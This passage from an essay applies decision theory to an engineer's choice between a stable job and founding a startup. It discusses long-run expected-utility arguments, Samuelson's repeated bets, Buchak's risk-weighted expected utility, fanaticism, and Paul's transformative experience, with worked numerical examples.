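The textbook chapter *Why MEU?* (MEU means "maximize expected utility") explains the argument with a fair coin. A bet costs 40 pence and pays £1 on heads, so it either gains 60 pence or loses 40, and its expected gain is 10 pence. By the law of large numbers, over many bets the share of heads almost certainly settles near a half and the average gain near 10 pence. For a coin, this happens quickly. The chance that 40% or fewer of the tosses come up tails is 38% with 10 tosses and under 3% with 100.

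Averaging over repeated attempts works much more slowly when successes are rare. An investor with 100 companies has an 87% chance of at least one success, but a founder who fills a 40-year career with five eight-year attempts has only a 9.6% chance. The table also gives the chance that the successes bring in more than the lost wages, which are $440,000 per attempt.

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success | Chance of ending ahead of the job |
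|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 87% | 60% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 71% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 96% |

The startup's expected value is only slightly higher than the job's, so it takes thousands of attempts before a founder's average result is almost sure to exceed the job's. Stopping failing attempts early helps, because they then last 3.2 years on average and about 12 fit into a career, which gives the founder a 22% chance that one of them succeeds. The other 78% of founders finish behind a colleague who kept the job, although each attempt was worth $319,000 more than the job on average.

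Nobody faces the same decision thousands of times, but the blog post *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* shows that the long-run argument also works for a series of different decisions, under some conditions. The results have to be independent, earlier results must not change which decisions come later, and no single decision can be vastly bigger than the rest. The post describes the last condition as fairly realistic, but founding a company violates it. The engineer's payoff has a standard deviation of $3.5 million, while a thousand small gambles with a standard deviation of $1,000 each have a combined standard deviation of only about $32,000, so they can't average out the result of the startup. The long-run argument is therefore a very weak reason to follow expected values when choosing whether to found a company, though it is a good reason when choosing whether to insure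 a phone.

### Adding bets and dividing them

Samuelson (1963) gives an example of how easily people misjudge repeated bets. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, he recalls offering his lunch colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or cost them $100. One refused because they "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but was willing to make 100 such bets. Over 100 tosses the average gain is $5,000, and the chance of losing money is less than 1 in 1,000.

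Samuelson thought the colleague was making a mistake. If the colleague would refuse a single toss however much they had won or lost so far, they would refuse the 100th toss after playing 99, so a contract for 100 tosses is worse than a contract for 99. The same reasoning makes 99 worse than 98, and so on down to the single toss they refused. Anyone who maximizes expected utility and would refuse the bet at every level of wealth they might reach must therefore refuse the whole series.

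Few people would refuse Samuelson's bet at every level of wealth, and he admits in a footnote that a long series might be acceptable to those who wouldn't. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argues that refusing one good bet but accepting a long series of them can be compatible with expected utility theory. But Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, finds that it usually isn't for people who become more willing to risk a given sum as they get richer, which includes anyone with logarithmic utility. The more bets there are in a series, the more wealth these people need before they accept it. Someone with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 needs $401 to accept one of Samuelson's tosses and $1,103 to accept 11.

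Repeating the startup doesn't help the engineer either. With logarithmic utility, founding one company over eight fixed years is as bad as losing $386,000, and committing to five in a row, over 40 years, is as bad as losing $1.5 million.

Samuelson explains that an insurer adds risks by covering more ships, and its owners are safer only if more of them share the total. The colleague should have asked for 100 tosses at $2 against $1. An investor in startups does the same by splitting one sum among many companies. Suppose 100 engineers each found a company and agree to share every payoff equally. Each still gives up $440,000 but now receives $250,000 for every success in the group. The expected value stays at $1,230,000, but the chance of getting no payoff falls from 98% to 13%. With logarithmic utility, the startup's worth to each engineer rises from $784,000 to $1,182,000, slightly more than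 the job pays.

Such an agreement would be hard to keep. Each engineer would own 1% of the payoff from their own work, so they would have little reason to work hard, and anyone who thought their company better than the others would refuse to join. People who don't found startups can therefore divide the risk more easily than founders can.

### Staking everything

Repetition can also make an expected-value maximizer almost certain to lose everything. The blog post on long-run arguments describes a gambler with £1 who may bet everything they own on each toss of a fair coin. Heads triples the money and tails loses it all. Each bet raises the expected total by 50%, so a gambler who cares only about that total always bets everything. After ten tosses, the expected total is about £58, but the gambler has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of holding £59,049 and otherwise has nothing.

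A gambler with logarithmic utility would stake a quarter of their money on each toss. Their expected total grows by only 12.5% per toss, but after 100 tosses at least half of these gamblers have £361 or more. By then, almost everyone who bet everything on each toss has lost all their money.

*Why MEU?* gives a similar example with startups. Each has a 20% chance of returning ten times the investment and otherwise returns nothing. An investor who puts everything into one startup and reinvests all the proceeds in the next, for ten rounds, has about a 1 in 10 million chance of ending up with anything. In the chapter's second case, the investor gets a new £100,000 every year for ten years, puts each sum into a different startup and never reinvests the proceeds. This investor has an 89% chance of ending up with at least the £1 million they would have had by keeping the money in a bank.

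In the first version, unlike the second, a failure takes away the money for the next bet. A founder mainly risks their wages, and can still earn wages the year after a failure. Founders are therefore more like the investor with new money every year, except that they can make only a few bets. But a founder who puts savings, a house and the proceeds of one company into the next is more like the gambler.

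### Consistent preferences

Another defense of expected utility applies to a single choice. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences obey a few rules, or axioms, chooses as if they were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One axiom is transitivity, which means someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another is independence, which means someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B when the other 90% is the same in both.

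The argument for the axioms is that people who break them can end up worse off for certain. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a penny for each swap and finish with what they started with, three pennies poorer. A person who sees this coming will stop early, but *Why MEU?* sets out a series of offers that leaves even someone who plans ahead with something worse than they could have had for free.

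This argument supports maximizing expected utility, not expected dollars, and the utilities come from the person's own preferences. Suppose we ask the engineer what chance of getting $25,730,000, and otherwise $730,000, would be exactly as good as the job. If they answer 13.2%, then on a scale where the startup's worst result is 0 and its best is 1, the job has a utility of 0.132. At a 2% chance of success, the startup has an expected utility of 0.02, so they should keep the job. An engineer who answers 1.76% is equally consistent but risk-neutral, and should found the company.

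The axioms therefore can't settle whether the engineer should take the risk. They can expose a contradiction, for example if the engineer would need a 13% chance of success to give up the job but resigns for a 2% chance. In that case, the engineer either has a reason other than money or is making a mistake.

### Buchak's alternative

Some people break the independence axiom on purpose. In an example that *Why MEU?* adapts from the economist Maurice Allais, a bag holds 80 red balls, 19 green and one blue. A player can choose to win £1,000 if the ball drawn is green or blue, or £1,200 only if it is green. Many people take the £1,200 option because the chances of winning are almost the same. But if red also pays £1,000 under either option, the first option pays £1,000 for certain, and many people switch to it.

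No utility function fits both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that

0.19 × *u*(£1,200) > 0.20 × *u*(£1,000)

and the second implies the opposite. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that these choices can be rational. In her view expected utility theory leaves out a part of practical reasoning, which is how much weight a person gives to the worse and the better possible results. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, compares two people who prefer $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory has to treat Bob as if extra money mattered less to him.

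Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, illustrates the theory with a choice between a startup and a dull, stable job. The job has a utility of 4. The startup has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7, so its expected utility is 4.01. The same number results from starting with the worst outcome and adding each improvement, multiplied by the chance of getting at least that much:

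1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility replaces each of these probabilities with a function of it, *r*(*p*), which runs from 0 to 1 and never falls as *p* rises. In general,

REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*P*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

where the outcomes run from worst to best and *P*₂ is the chance of getting the second-worst outcome or better. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², improvements that are unlikely count for much less, and the startup in Buchak's example is worth 3.10. If *r*(*p*) is the square root of *p*, they count for more, and it is worth 4.88. Squaring the probabilities also produces both of the popular choices with the colored balls, even if every pound has the same utility.

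For the engineer, with dollars as utility, the startup over eight fixed years is worth

$730,000 + *r*(0.02) × $25,000,000

and the job is worth $1,170,000 under any weighting.

| Weighting | Startup, eight fixed years | Startup, with early stopping | Break-even chance, eight fixed years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*² | $740,000 | $953,000 | 13.3% |
| *p* | $1,230,000 | $1,489,000 | 1.76% |
| Square root of *p* | $4.3 million | $4.5 million | 0.03% |

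Squaring the probability gives the average result the engineer would get if they had to run the gamble twice and keep the worse outcome, so a 2% chance counts as 4 in 10,000. The startup's advantage over eight fixed years is so small that a much milder weighting removes it. The job is better if *r*(*p*) is *p* raised to any power above about 1.03.

Under expected utility theory, an altruist should be almost risk-neutral if each extra dollar they donate does as much good as the last. Buchak's theory allows them to care more about doing some good for certain. If a probability *p* is weighted as *p*², a 2% chance of giving away $20 million counts the same as a certain gift of $8,000, far less than the $151,000 the engineer could give from the job. The case for risky altruistic careers therefore assumes both ordinary expected utility theory and causes that can use the money.

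### Risk aversion over a lifetime

Buchak's theory can explain the choices of Samuelson's colleague. With the risk function *p*² and dollars as utility, one toss is worth −$25, but any series of three or more is worth accepting, and 100 tosses are worth over $4,000. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, uses this result to object to the theory. Thoma argues that everyone faces many risky choices in life, and that a person who makes the best plan for all of them together and sticks to it should accept almost every small gamble with a positive expected value. The theory therefore gives nearly the same advice about small gambles as expected utility theory, which is simpler.

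Someone who avoids this conclusion by considering each gamble separately can justify almost any choice by deciding which gambles to group together, and their weighting no longer describes a stable attitude to risk. Someone who expects to refuse each toss separately would also pay up to about $4,000 now to be forced to accept 100 of them, even though they could accept them for free.

Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, proves that risk-averse theories often agree with expected value over a long enough series of decisions. But the series may have to be longer than a life, and however long it is, the theories still disagree with expected value if the stakes are high enough. Wilkinson gives career choice as an example of a decision with such high stakes that people may never face a similar one. If people can't commit to a lifelong plan, the theories also disagree about decisions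 near the end of life, when few other risks remain.

One of Wilkinson's calculations understates how many repetitions it takes for the disagreement to end. Wilkinson compares a donation that certainly cures one person of blindness with a 1% chance of curing 101, and reports that 11 repetitions make the gamble better under *p*². But the chance of at least one success in 11 tries is 10.5%, which squares to 1.1%, so the 11 gambles are worth about 1.1 cures, compared with 11 from the certain donations. By the same formula, the gamble becomes better only after about 320,000 repetitions, which strengthens Wilkinson's case.

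The engineer's numbers support Wilkinson too. Under *p*², the startup over eight fixed years would become better than the job only after about 1,100 independent attempts. Other risks in the engineer's life could have the same effect only if their combined standard deviation were almost $60 million. Thoma's objection is convincing for her examples of lunches and small bets, but it has little force against a risk-averse choice of career.

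### Other objections to Buchak's theory

The standard theory can also explain the choices in the colored-ball example if the outcomes include more than money. Someone who draws the blue ball after turning down a guaranteed £1,000 gets nothing and feels terrible, while someone who loses a gamble they would probably have lost anyway feels much less regret. *Why MEU?* recommends checking whether the outcomes leave out something like regret before rejecting expected utility. One defender of the standard theory argues that it can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows.

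For a risk-neutral engineer, treating failure as $500,000 worse than the money alone suggests has the same effect on the startup's value as using *p*². The two explanations therefore recommend the same choice, but they aren't equally easy to accept. Many founders who fail would regret it, though perhaps not enough to equal a $500,000 loss. Like Buchak's Bob, an engineer might feel no regret and still want to be sure of a decent income. If the description of an outcome can include anything, the standard theory no longer rules out any choice.

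In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) discusses a small study of choices about health as evidence about which explanation is right. Of 38 people, 14 made choices like those in Allais's example, and seven of them gave reasons for both choices. Two people's reasons fit Buchak's theory, two people's suggested a dislike of losses compared with some starting point, and three people's were a mixture. Buchak agrees that it is irrational to let the description of a choice change that starting point.

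The same article answers an objection by Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg, who point out that having money is a gamble. A person with $1 million may buy a house and love it, or buy one with lead in the soil. Under Buchak's theory, the weighting has to apply to how life finally turns out, and Thoma and Weisberg show that this makes the Allais choices hard to explain. Buchak replies that the choices are easier to explain if money mainly makes very bad lives less likely.

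The objection is useful here because the engineer's table treats the job as certain. If the job had a 10% chance of leaving the engineer with only $730,000, a risk-neutral person would value it at $1,126,000 and someone using *p*² at $1,086,000. The startup would still be much worse under *p*², but the gap would be smaller.

*Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) extends the theory by allowing infinite weights. If the worst outcome has infinite weight, the engineer keeps the job whenever the startup could fail, however likely success is, because failure is worse than the job. Older rules based only on the worst outcome give the same result, but they rank a 2% and a 50% chance of $25 million equally if failure pays the same. Easwaran's rule ranks the 50% chance higher. If both the best and the worst outcomes have infinite weight, the rule can't compare the startup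 with the job.

### Very small probabilities

Expected value can also favor gambles that almost never succeed. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen imagines a devil who offers a dying person ten times as many years of happy life in exchange for a 0.1% smaller chance of getting any. Each trade raises the expected years of happy life, but after 50,000 of them, the person almost certainly dies at once. The person can avoid this by ignoring probabilities below some threshold, but must then at some point refuse a vastly better prize because its probability is very slightly lower.

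A 2% chance is far above any sensible threshold, so such rules leave the engineer's choice unchanged. They affect the average payoff for venture-backed founders more, because a few founders receive so much of it. If we keep the heavy tail estimated earlier but count payoffs too rare to pass the threshold as equal to the largest one that does, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 hardly changes the average of $5.6 million. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about $3.9 million, and 1 in 100 reduces it to about $2 million. At 1 in 100, the engineer would need a 22% chance of raising venture capital, up from 7.9%, for the startup to match the job over eight years. But a threshold that high is hard to defend, since people reasonably buy insurance against rarer disasters.

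### A life one has not lived

To use any of these rules, a person needs to know how good each outcome would be for them. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some choices, people can't know this. A person can't know what it is like to have a child until they have one, and having one may change what they care about. Paul compares this to deciding whether to become a vampire when every vampire says they love it but no human can imagine what it is like.

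Founding a company can raise both problems. The engineer can look up salaries and success rates but may have no idea what it is like to be responsible for other people's jobs while the money runs out. They may also come to love independence so much that they can't bear an ordinary job, or come to value quiet evenings more than anything a company could buy. If the engineer would be glad of either choice after making it, that later satisfaction doesn't help them choose.

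One reply is that people can estimate the value of an experience they can't imagine by asking others who have had it. With logarithmic utility and early stopping, the engineer should found the company if running it is worth at least about $36,000 a year to them. Suppose that half of the former founders they ask would have paid $100,000 a year for the experience, and the other half would have paid $20,000 a year to avoid it. The average is $40,000, so an engineer with no reason to think they differ from these founders should probably go ahead. Paul objects that someone who chooses this way treats their own life as a statistic and gives up deciding for themselves what to care about. That seems too strong, because people follow a doctor's advice about operations they have never had, and the choice to trust the evidence is still theirs. A more serious problem is that survivorship bias and people's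 habit of talking up their own choices would distort the answers.

Asking others doesn't settle whether present or future preferences should count if the experience changes them. Some philosophers would give weight to both, but there is no generally accepted way to set the weights. Paul suggests choosing instead by whether the person wants to find out who they would become. An engineer who is curious about that has a reason to found the company, and payoff data can't supply that reason. But eight years of employment will also change the engineer, so the same question applies to the job.

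The problem is smaller for a startup than for having a child, because founders can go back to a job. The engineer can also learn part of what the life is like by spending six months of evenings selling a first version to customers. But they won't learn what it is like to dismiss ten people in the fourth year, or whether they would still want their old job by then.
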